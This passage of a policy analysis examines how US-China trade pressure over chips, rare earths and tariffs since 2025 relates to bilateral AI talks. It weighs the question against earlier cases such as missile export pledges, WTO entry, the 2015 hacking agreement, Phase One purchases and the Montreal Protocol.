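| Tariffs and market access | $308 billion of imports in 2025 | Weeks, once legally in force | High for importers and shoppers | Falling as China finds other customers |
| **China** | | | | |
| Rare earths | 91 per cent of refining for magnet metals | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Low at first; encourages competitors | Several years, longest for heavy rare earths |
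| Market for US companies | Large for firms such as Apple | Days to months | Moderate; risks jobs and investment | Lasting, but weaker if companies leave |
| Farm purchases | $12.6 billion of soybeans in 2024 | One harvest | Low while Brazil can supply enough | Renewable each year |
| Refusing US chips | About 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong | Immediate | High for Chinese AI companies | Grows as Chinese chips improve |

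## What has putting technology controls into trade talks achieved since 2025?

Since 2025 the United States has relaxed or suspended several technology controls on China. In return it has received rare earths, farm purchases and a share of chip revenue, but it has never publicly asked for an AI commitment. The two governments agreed on AI talks and an incident channel in 2026. The same officials handled trade and AI, but no published text makes either depend on the other.

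| Date | Pressure | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tariffs from both sides; US licences for the H20; Chinese licences for rare earths | Nothing | Nothing |
| May 2025, Geneva | Tariffs above 100 per cent | Lower tariffs for 90 days | Lower tariffs; a promise to lift other countermeasures |
| June 2025, London | New US export curbs; slow rare earth licences | Withdrawal of the new curbs | Faster licences |
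| July and August 2025 | Continuing shortage of magnets | H20 sales, for 15 per cent of revenue | Minerals, by Washington's account only |
| October 2025, Busan | US rule on subsidiaries; wider rare earth controls; threat of a 100 per cent tariff | Suspension of the rule; a tariff cut | Suspension of the wider controls; soybean purchases |
| December 2025 | None | H200 sales, for a 25 per cent share | Nothing announced |
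| September 2026, Washington | Truce due to end in November | Two more months; proposed tariff cuts | The same |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access to chips | Nothing | Nothing; a threat of countermeasures |

### Chips and rare earths in 2025

In April 2025 the United States and China retaliated against each other for several days, raising American tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent. On 4 April China also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Exports were still allowed, but officials could take weeks over each application, and carmakers soon ran short. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

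Five days after China's announcement, the US Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Washington said the H20 might end up in Chinese supercomputers, and it did not offer to lift the restriction in exchange for anything.

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and cut the new tariffs for 90 days, to 30 per cent on Chinese goods and 10 per cent on American goods. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. American officials thought this promise covered rare earths, and when shipments stayed slow they accused Beijing of breaking the deal. Beijing, in turn, objected to a Commerce Department warning, issued just after the Geneva meeting, that companies anywhere could violate American law by using Huawei's Ascend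 chips.

Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, and lifted those restrictions after the London talks in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls, had not attended the Geneva talks but joined the American team in London. American officials had long told Beijing that security controls were not negotiable, but in London they negotiated over some of them. Linking controls to trade worked there in a narrow sense, since each side removed an obstacle it had put up that spring. But China kept its licensing system, so it could slow shipments again whenever it liked.

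In July the administration said it would license the H20, which was a bigger step because Washington had restricted that chip for security reasons, not to gain leverage in trade talks. Lutnick and Bessent connected the decision to the talks, although American officials had earlier denied that they would swap chips for rare earths. Beijing denied any exchange. If Washington did trade the H20 for rare earths, it got magnets for its factories but no promise about what Chinese developers would do with the chips.

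In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. The money came from American companies, so it put no pressure on China. The deal also weakened the security argument for the original restriction, because giving the government a share of the revenue does not make the chips less dangerous. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October.

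### The Busan truce

Both governments escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider rare earth controls. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence for some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Chinese officials would have judged case by case any export meant for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. China was now using rare earths, its main source of leverage, against the American AI industry, much as Washington had used chips against China's. Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and export controls on critical software.

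Trump and Xi settled this dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and halved the 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over Chinese exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans. It also agreed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

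The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed rare earth controls, while China's commerce ministry announced only that it was suspending the October measures. The licensing system from April remained, which probably explains why the Americans were still complaining a year later. In early November 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, urged He Lifeng to take "concrete actions" on rare earths and farm purchases, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*.

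Busan is the clearest case of successful linkage in the period. Each government gave up a new control because the other did, and each could restore its own if the other cheated. But both concessions were of the same kind and easy to observe, whereas a promise to test AI models would be harder to check. Customs data show whether magnets are arriving, and the suspension of a blacklist is public.

### The H200 decision

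Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. Because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration collects its share as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. According to Domino Theory, a news site covering Taiwan and China, the Commerce Department issued the licensing rules in January 2026 but kept its controls on newer designs such as the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's next generation.

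Trump said that Xi had responded positively, but neither government announced anything that China would do in return. The offer was the best opportunity so far to ask for an AI commitment, because the truce was five weeks old, Chinese companies wanted the chips, and the decision was entirely Trump's. He could have made the licences conditional on official AI talks, for example, which Beijing had wanted anyway, but he asked Nvidia for money instead. Beijing was then slow to approve imports, which made the offer worth less than it had seemed, so a condition might have achieved little.

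The revenue share also gives Washington a small financial reason to keep allowing chip sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion in licensed chips in China in its latest quarter, and a 25% share of that would be $600 million. That is trivial in the federal budget, but a government that earns money from the sales will find it harder to persuade Beijing that it might stop them for the sake of safety.

### Extending the truce in 2026

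The truce held after the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. Those included the tariffs he had suspended under the truce, so part of what Washington was offering to hold back no longer had a legal basis. Its remaining offer was probably to keep the export restrictions suspended and to show restraint in using other tariff laws.

At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. China also agreed to buy Boeing aircraft and farm goods and to let American beef and poultry back in, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). News of the AI dialogue came separately.

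On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of 10 November. Under the truce, the United States suspends some tariffs and restrictions while China keeps supplying rare earths to American manufacturers, as IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026) reports. Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said that China was keeping its promise to buy soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

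Two days later the governments announced that they had agreed on recommendations to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) lists American farm goods, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese small appliances, toys and decorations. The cuts would cover 1,619 American products but only 77 Chinese ones, according to AP's *US, China Agree To Tariff Cuts On $30 Billion Worth Of Goods* (2026). They would apply to more than a quarter of US exports to China, by 2025 value, but only about a tenth of US imports from China.

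The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video. It is an unpromising place to bargain over AI because it covers only "non-sensitive" goods, which excludes chips and presumably rare earths. Its members can negotiate over goods such as toys and soybeans, but Bessent, He and the two presidents still handle the controls that matter most to both governments.

### The chip rule of November 2026

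Three days after that meeting, the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The department presented it as closing a loophole and did not offer to withdraw it in exchange for concessions from China. The rule did not tighten controls in every respect. According to Morrison Foerster, it also formally cancelled most of a Biden-era system that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide.

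Beijing objected the next day. Its foreign ministry said the rule violated the two sides' common understandings, and it promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to "consultation and cooperation", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Neither ministry named a countermeasure or mentioned the AI dialogue.

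The truce may have delayed tougher enforcement before then. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024. If Trump was right, American officials may have been giving up some enforcement to protect relations with China, without China having to ask.

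### Did any AI commitment depend on a trade concession?

Nothing on the public record shows that the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue depended on each other. The September agreements covered both but did not say that the tariff cuts would lapse if the dialogue failed, or the reverse. ChinaTechNews describes the AI discussions as separate from the economic ones. According to The Straits Times, Bessent presented the AI dialogue, the Board of Trade and China's farm purchases as parallel results of the summits in his November speech.

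Officials might keep a condition secret, so their behaviour is also evidence. If Beijing had agreed to AI talks in return for relief on chips, the November rule would have given it a strong reason to suspend them. Xi instead met Trump on schedule and discussed AI with him. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), he also welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. This suggests that the AI talks were separate from the dispute over chips, or at least that China did not want to link the two that week.

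The lack of any announced working session on AI in November is a reason for doubt. Chinese officials may have quietly delayed the session in response to the rule, or they may have been short of time. A session early in 2027, with the rule still in force, would make it unlikely that the rule caused the delay.

The trade and AI talks are still connected. Bessent and He run both, and the truce made it politically possible for Trump and Xi to meet three times in seven months. It is hard to imagine the two leaders setting up an AI hotline if tariffs had stayed above 100 per cent. Calm trade relations probably helped the AI talks more than any threat or offer did.

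### Why did Beijing and Washington start talking about AI?

Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that he did not think "we would be having the same discussions" if China were as far ahead as the United States was. Domino Theory, which reported the remark, notes that he did not say what part export controls had played. He made a related argument in June, which Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

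His claim is hard to test because China has never been ahead. It also doesn't explain the timing well. The United States led throughout 2025, yet it let the official AI talks lapse that year, and Beijing had wanted such talks all along. The American lead may explain Washington's willingness to talk better than Beijing's, since officials who think they are winning have less to fear from talking. If so, the lead helped the talks begin but did not force China into them.

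Another account is that China used rare earths as leverage. China restricted them in April 2025, and within about three months Washington had withdrawn its newest export curbs and reversed its position on the H20. When China threatened far wider controls in October, Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule. This is strong evidence that China's leverage worked on trade and technology controls, and Lutnick more or less acknowledged that it did.

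Rare earths explain the later chip decisions less well. Nvidia lobbied hard throughout, and some of Trump's advisers argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The H200 decision came after China had agreed to ease its rare earth controls, so lobbying and the revenue share are likelier causes. The November 2026 rule shows that Washington was still willing to tighten controls. As far as anyone has reported, China did not use rare earths to ask for AI talks, so its leverage explains why American controls loosened in 2025 but not why the dialogue began in 2026.

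Shared alarm about new models is the explanation that best fits the timing of the AI dialogue. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in spring 2026, and by 6 May the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the two governments were considering AI talks. Trade pressure had peaked in April and October 2025 without producing an AI dialogue. The dialogue came when neither side was making a large new threat.

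Alarm over the Mythos model is only part of the explanation. According to China's account of the Busan meeting, Xi had already named AI as a promising area for cooperation in October 2025, months before Mythos. The model probably mattered more in Washington, which had been the reluctant side, and the May summit then gave both leaders an occasion to agree. Trade policy brought about the summit, but there is little evidence that chips, tariffs or rare earths determined what the two governments said about AI there.

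### What is left for Miami

The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The United States and China agreed in principle to extend their trade talks, according to 이's *구체 합의보다 안정적 관리 택한 2개월 만의 미중 선전 정상회담* (2026). That leaves most economic issues for the Group of 20 summit in mid-December, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

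Another extension of the trade truce is the easiest result, and Bessent said in September that Washington was open to one. The presidents could also approve the $30 billion of tariff cuts. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. A farm deal would also help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. The September summit already produced a working group on agriculture and a deal on American coal for 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

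The November chip rule will be harder to settle, but its timetable leaves time to bargain. The Commerce Department is taking public comments until 19 January, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until about 17 February to get a licence. Washington could therefore soften the rule, or grant licences generously, without appearing to repeal it under pressure. If it did so in return for a Chinese step on AI, such as an agreed list of incidents to report, that would be the first open exchange of a technology control for an AI commitment.

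Trump may have less freedom to make such an offer after Miami. A new Congress with Democratic majorities takes office in early January, a week before the truce expires. Senators have already proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips sold to China, according to ABC News. Trump could veto such a bill, but if it became law, Beijing could no longer be sure of receiving the chips he promised.

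## When has trade pressure changed Chinese policy before?

The United States has never publicly asked China for an AI commitment in return for trade relief, so the talks since 2025 do not show how China would respond. Earlier disputes are better evidence. Between 1991 and 2020, the United States used trade, sanctions or the threat of them to press China on human rights, missile exports, market access, hacking and purchases of American goods. China made substantial promises on all of these except human rights, but it kept some better than others.

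### How often does economic pressure work?

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 174 attempts since 1914 to change a country's policy by cutting off trade, finance or aid, or threatening to. They scored each attempt from 1 to 4 for how far the target complied and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a result of 9 or more out of 16 as a success. Some attempts had several targets or phases, so they judged 204 outcomes in all and rated 34 per cent as successes. Modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and demands for major policy changes about 30 per cent.

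*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) argues that an earlier edition of the study counted far too many successes. That edition claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted only five. Of the other 35, he argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 and found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession. He judged that six were not economic sanctions and three were too unclear to classify. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, defended the findings, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

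Much of this dispute is about how much credit sanctions deserve. Pape asks whether they can achieve a political goal by themselves. Hufbauer and colleagues credit them if they contribute substantially to a wider campaign, even one that includes military force. An AI negotiation would involve diplomacy and offers but presumably no force, so neither test fits exactly. The American think tank CNAS (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 per cent for most targeted ones, including those aimed at a single sector, as controls on AI chips are.

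Pape also leaves out disputes purely about trade, where he accepts that pressure can work. He counts a threat to punish China over human rights as a sanction, but a threat over copyright as part of a trade war. Most threats over AI would count as sanctions, because the demands would concern how a government handles a security risk rather than the terms on which it trades. American successes in opening Chinese markets are therefore weaker evidence that trade pressure would work on AI than they seem.

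Success rates also vary in ways that matter for China. Hufbauer and colleagues found that modest demands on autocracies succeeded 39 per cent of the time, while those in their category of "other major policy changes" succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. These groups are small, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is wide. In four-fifths of their cases, the country applying the pressure had an economy more than ten times as large as the target's, whereas the American economy is less than twice the size of China's. Pape argues that pressure fails because nationalism makes people willing to bear hardship and a capable government can find substitutes for what it has lost. That explanation also fits a large target such as China.

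William Norris, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, has tried to say when pressure should work. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, summarises the three conditions in his recent work:

- The target needs the trade more than the country that threatens to stop it.
- The target cannot easily buy the same thing, or sell its own goods, elsewhere.
- The demand is small enough for the target to concede.

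An earlier version, *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics* (Norris, 2010), adds that a government must be able to control its own companies, since companies do most of the trading. Norris regards all of these conditions as necessary, so the attempt should fail if any one of them is not met.

### Human rights and trade status, 1993–1994

In May 1993 President Clinton made China's trade status depend on human rights. China had "most favoured nation" status, which meant only that its goods paid the same tariffs as those of most other countries. The president had to renew this status every year. Clinton renewed it in 1993 but ordered that the next renewal would require freer emigration, an end to exports of prison-made goods, and "overall, significant progress" on matters such as political prisoners and the protection of Tibetan culture.

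The threat was large because China depended on trade between the two countries far more than the United States did. The United States bought about $31.5 billion of Chinese goods in 1993, roughly a third of China's exports by the American count. Without most-favored-nation status, many of those goods would have faced tariffs several times higher, and no other market could have quickly taken so many shoes and toys.

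The pressure failed because of what the United States demanded. Four years after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, party leaders saw tolerating dissidents as a danger to their rule. Police detained several dissidents around the time Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Beijing in March 1994, and Premier Li Peng told Christopher that China would not accept American ideas of human rights.

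Beijing also had good reason to doubt the threat. American companies lobbied hard for renewal, and some of Clinton's own economic officials questioned the policy in public. On 26 May 1994 Clinton acknowledged that China had not made the required progress, but he renewed its trade status anyway and ended the link with human rights. He said the United States had "reached the end of the usefulness of that policy". China had freed a few well-known prisoners and agreed to cooperate on inspections for prison labour, but the main demand had failed within a year.

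CNAS (2026) advises governments to decide in advance what would show that economic pressure is failing. Clinton set such a test, with a deadline, but he lacked enough support at home to carry out the penalty when China failed it. The deadline therefore put more pressure on him than on Beijing.

Hufbauer and colleagues give American human rights sanctions on China since 1989 a score of only 2 out of 16, though that score covers other measures as well as the trade threat. According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, the first measures after Tiananmen were mild, and informed officials had little hope that they would change Chinese policy.

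### Missile exports and satellite launches, 1991–2002

The demand on missiles was narrower. Washington wanted China, which was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, to follow its rules. Governments in the regime restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. American officials were most concerned about the M-11, which they said China was supplying to Pakistan. China argued that the missile fell short of the limit, and the Americans replied that it would fly far enough with a lighter warhead.

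Export licences for satellites gave the United States unusual leverage over China. China offered cheap launches to foreign satellite operators, but most commercial satellites were American or contained American parts, and could not go to China without a US licence. China's launch business had few other customers, while American satellite owners could use European or Russian rockets at a higher price.

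In 1991 Washington imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies and blocked satellite exports. Beijing agreed to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the United States lifted the sanctions in March 1992. In August 1993 it imposed new sanctions over M-11 missile technology sent to Pakistan. In October 1994 China promised not to export any missile capable of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, whatever warhead was fitted, and Washington lifted the new sanctions.

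In 1998 the Clinton administration offered to make it easier for China to launch American satellites if it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, but China declined. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of controlled exports. In return the United States waived penalties for past sales and agreed to consider licences for satellite launches again. The United States sanctioned another Chinese company in September 2001, and China published its export rules and the promised list in August 2002.

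The two governments never agreed on whether China had kept its promises. American intelligence agencies said publicly in 1999 that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. Beijing denied breaking any promises, and argued that its 2000 promise did not cover contracts signed earlier. Washington kept penalising Chinese companies over missile technology after 2002. But China largely stopped selling complete missiles of the kind the regime restricts, and the complaints increasingly concerned parts, materials and technical help.

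Hufbauer and colleagues score American pressure over Chinese weapons proliferation at 4 out of 16. That seems fair for Pakistan, which China valued as a partner against India, but too low if the export rules are counted. China had no published missile control list in 1991 and had a detailed one in 2002, and it made several of its promises just as Washington lifted or waived sanctions. Norris's first two conditions held for most of the period. Whether the third held depended on the customer, since China could give up sales to some countries more easily than its support for Pakistan.

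The case also shows why it can help to put pressure on a government as well as its companies. The arms companies that Washington sanctioned did little business in America, so the sanctions did them little harm. Satellite licences affected China's launch business, and only the Chinese government could weigh that business against the missile trade as a whole. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger say the advantage of coercing a government is that it may be able to influence domestic companies that the foreign power cannot easily reach.

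The satellite trade also created a security risk. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches in the mid-1990s, and US officials concluded that the advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress tightened the licensing rules in 1998, which made it harder for presidents to deliver the reward they had been offering. Commercial launches of American satellites in China did not resume after the promise of 2000. By the mid-2000s, Chinese rockets were launching European satellites built without restricted American parts.

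### Entry into the World Trade Organization, 1986–2001

China applied in 1986 to join the global trade system that became the World Trade Organization (WTO). It first had to negotiate terms with the existing members. The hardest talks, with the United States, ended in November 1999, and China became a member in December 2001.

In the negotiations over China's entry to the World Trade Organization, the main American leverage was an offer of secure access to foreign markets and an end to the annual American vote on China's trade status. In exchange, China cut its average tariff from about 15 per cent in 2001 to just under 10 per cent in 2005, lowered the tariff on cars to 25 per cent, and let foreign companies into parts of banking, insurance and telecoms. It also accepted terms that most members did not face, including a rule that let other members restrict sudden surges of Chinese imports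 for twelve years.

These were large concessions, but part of the Chinese leadership wanted them. Premier Zhu Rongji hoped that foreign competition would force wasteful state companies to reform, and he could use the WTO against officials who resisted. Sheehan's warning that a government will do a favour half-heartedly applies less when some of its leaders want the change anyway. Norris's other conditions also held. China needed membership more than the members needed China, and it had no alternative organisation to join.

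China made most of the tariff cuts it had promised on joining the WTO on time, and it rewrote many laws. Other members could also challenge its policies before the WTO's judges, who ruled against its export quotas on rare earths in 2014. China abolished the quotas the next year. This is striking given how useful rare earths have since been to China, although the ruling did not stop it from later building a licensing system for rare earth exports.

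The broader bargain disappointed American officials, who complained about subsidies, pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, and the state's power over business. In early 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry into the WTO on those terms. Unlike tariffs, "a market economy" was hard to specify and check, and once China was a member, the United States could no longer threaten to keep it out.

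### The promise on commercial hacking, 2015

By 2015 American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing designs and business plans. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in May 2014. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that knowingly used what they stole. By late August, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the press had reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

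Beijing quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, its top security official, to negotiate. On 25 September Xi and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for problems with requests for help. Washington did not impose the sanctions.

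All three of Norris's conditions held. Large Chinese companies could not easily do without American customers and the dollar. Such threats also mattered in 2024, when Chinese financial institutions stopped dealing with Russian counterparts because they feared Western sanctions, according to the Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026). The demand was also small, since it did not cover ordinary spying, including the theft of millions of US government personnel files that had come to light that summer. Because both presidents made the same promise, Xi did not have to present it as a concession.

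At first the promise seemed to work. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. However, the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, and the American charges had exposed some of the hackers. The threat of sanctions probably helped secure the promise, but it can't explain the whole decline.

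The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that Chinese activity had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the United States charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security and accused Beijing of breaking the promise, which China denied. Some specialists think commercial hacking fell for a time, while others think it moved from the army to more skilful teams at the ministry. The promise covered only theft for commercial gain, and outsiders can rarely tell why a hacker took a file, since the same design might interest both an intelligence service and a factory.

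By then the two countries were also in a tariff war, so China had less to lose by breaking the promise. That may have weakened it, although American officials had reported violations before the tariffs reached their peak.

### The Phase One purchases, 2020–2021

The Takshashila Institution writes that Washington coerced Beijing into accepting the Trump administration's demands as late as 2018. The trade war that began that year produced Chinese concessions, but not until January 2020, and China did not deliver all of them. Under the Phase One deal, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The United States halved one set of tariffs and cancelled another, but kept most of those it had already imposed.

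Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics later calculated that China had bought about 58 per cent of the total it had committed to. This was less than it had been buying before the trade war, so in effect it bought none of the extra $200 billion. Purchases of farm goods reached about 83 per cent of their target, and purchases of energy about 37 per cent.

The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, as does the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, since aircraft were to make up a large share of the purchases. But the targets were unrealistic from the start. State companies handle much of China's grain trade, which presumably made farm purchases easier to direct, but many other purchases depended on private companies and tourists who had no reason to meet a government quota. The deal required only a small political concession from China but more purchases than were commercially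 realistic, a possibility that Norris's third condition does not quite cover.

China did better on promises it could keep by changing a rule. It let foreign companies own more of their Chinese financial businesses, and it removed many of the regulations that had kept out American farm products. The deal had no neutral judge to settle disputes. Washington could have raised tariffs in response to the shortfall, but China could then have left the agreement. Washington imposed no penalty before the two-year period ended, and the US Trade Representative opened a formal investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025.

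The tariffs met Norris's first condition and partly met the second. In 2017 the United States bought about $505 billion of Chinese goods and sold China about $130 billion, so it could tax far more imports than China could. But many exporters kept their American customers by moving some production to countries such as Vietnam, and others found new customers. China Focus argues that none of the three conditions held for American tariffs and export controls over the past decade. That is roughly right for consumer goods but too strong for advanced chips, which China still can't replace in the quantities it needs.

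### How closely would an AI demand resemble these cases?

In the table, "partly" means a condition held for some of the trade or some of the demand. The last column gives the AI commitment that seems most similar.

| Case | Outcome | China depended more | No easy substitute | Small enough to concede | Closest AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, 1993–1994 | Failed; link dropped after a year | Yes | Mostly | No | Limits on capability |
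| Missile exports, 1991–2002 | Export rules after eleven years; disputed compliance | Yes | Yes, until later | Partly | Limits on releasing dangerous models |
| WTO entry, 1986–2001 | Most tariff cuts made; wider reforms disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, because reformers wanted it | Common testing standards |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Promise within weeks; apparent breaches by 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incident reporting |
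| Phase One, 2020–2021 | About 58 per cent of promised purchases | Yes | Partly | Politically yes, commercially no | Numerical targets |

The size of the demand predicts success better than the size of the threat. The threat to China's trade status was probably the most damaging of the five relative to its economy at the time, yet it achieved the least. A cap on the capability of Chinese models would meet similar resistance, since Beijing sees AI as essential to its security and growth. It would also lack the advantage of asking China to do something the United States already does, because Washington opposes such a cap on its own companies.

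Norris's conditions better predict whether China will make a promise than whether it will keep one. All three held in 2015, and the promise still seems to have lasted only about three years. A commitment to report AI incidents would share the 2015 promise's strengths, since it would be narrow and mutual and could come with a hotline. It would also share its weakness, because one government may not know that the other has had an incident, just as it may not know why a hacker stole a file.

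The missile case is the best guide to a promise to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. In both cases, Washington asks Beijing to restrict what Chinese companies send abroad, and the two governments soon argue about where the threshold lies and whether the promise covers earlier deals. Open-weight models are harder to control because a published model cannot be recalled, whereas a government that discovers one shipment of missile parts can still stop the next. The argument about the missile threshold lasted eleven years, which would be far too long for AI models.

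Testing standards look more like WTO entry if Chinese regulators want them for their own reasons, as some seem to, given how much testing China already requires. Beijing would also find such a promise easier to carry out than the Phase One purchases. China Focus counts perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries that work at the frontier, most of them tied to the state, and argues that officials could deal with them directly. But it warns that this advantage is shrinking as Chinese companies sell access to their models abroad and open-weight models spread.

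The Phase One deal is the least like an AI agreement, because an AI commitment would rarely require China to buy anything. A precise target, such as a limit on the compute used in training, makes a breach easier to identify if inspectors can measure it, but Phase One shows that this does not guarantee enforcement. Everyone could measure the shortfall in China's purchases, and Washington still did not act on it.

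China could hurt American companies in 1994 by buying aircraft from Airbus, and in 2018 by buying soybeans from Brazil. In 2025 it stopped their production lines by withholding rare earths, which it had not done in any of the older cases. An American president who threatened China over AI today would have to expect a reply of that kind, and Norris's first condition, which held in all five cases, would be much harder to meet.

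## What do the ozone and climate agreements show?

In most of those disputes, one government pressured another. A treaty can also use trade as leverage, by having countries that accept a common limit restrict trade with countries that do not. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, works this way, and China joined it in 1991. The main climate agreements have no such penalty, and China has accepted only the commitments that suited its domestic interests.

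### How the Montreal Protocol restricts trade

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production and use of CFCs and of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. They later agreed to phase out both completely, and every UN member has since joined the protocol.

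Without a penalty, a country that stayed out of the agreement could have gone on making cheap CFCs and taken over the market. UNEP's *Article 4*, as amended, therefore requires members to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to list products that contain these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from non-members. They considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell which solvent was used to clean a circuit board by inspecting it.

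According to Brack, who studied the protocol's trade measures, negotiators later disagreed about whether these bans were mainly meant to get more countries to join or to stop production moving to countries outside. The protocol also lets non-members trade freely if they meet the same limits and supply the data to prove it, so a government that dislikes the treaty can avoid the penalty without signing.

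Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got more time. Industrialised countries stopped making halons for most uses in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, but those developing countries had until 2010. At a 1990 meeting in London, the members also created a fund through which richer countries would pay for switching to other chemicals.

### Why China joined in 1991

*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) found from interviews with officials that Chinese ministries disagreed about the treaty. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because China could not otherwise export refrigerators made with CFCs to member countries. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that newly built CFC factories would close and that China would have to import the substitutes. The State Planning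 Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch, and worried about economic growth.

The ministries decided that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. China could bargain hard because it was the developing world's largest producer and user of these chemicals, and its use was growing fast. In Helsinki in 1989, it proposed an international fund, and it lobbied for one together with India. The fund began work on 1 January 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, and China joined the treaty on 14 June that year.

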